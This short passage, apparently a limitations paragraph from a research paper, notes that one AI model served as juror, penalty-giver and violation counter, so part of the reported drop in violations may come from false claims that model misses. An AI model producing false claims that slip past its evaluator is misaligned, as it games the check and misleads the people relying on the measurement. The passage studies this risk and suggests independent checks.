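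The same AI model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the violations afterwards. Some of the reduction in violations may therefore come from false claims that this model fails to notice. A different model, or people checking a sample of the arguments against the evidence, could measure how much.
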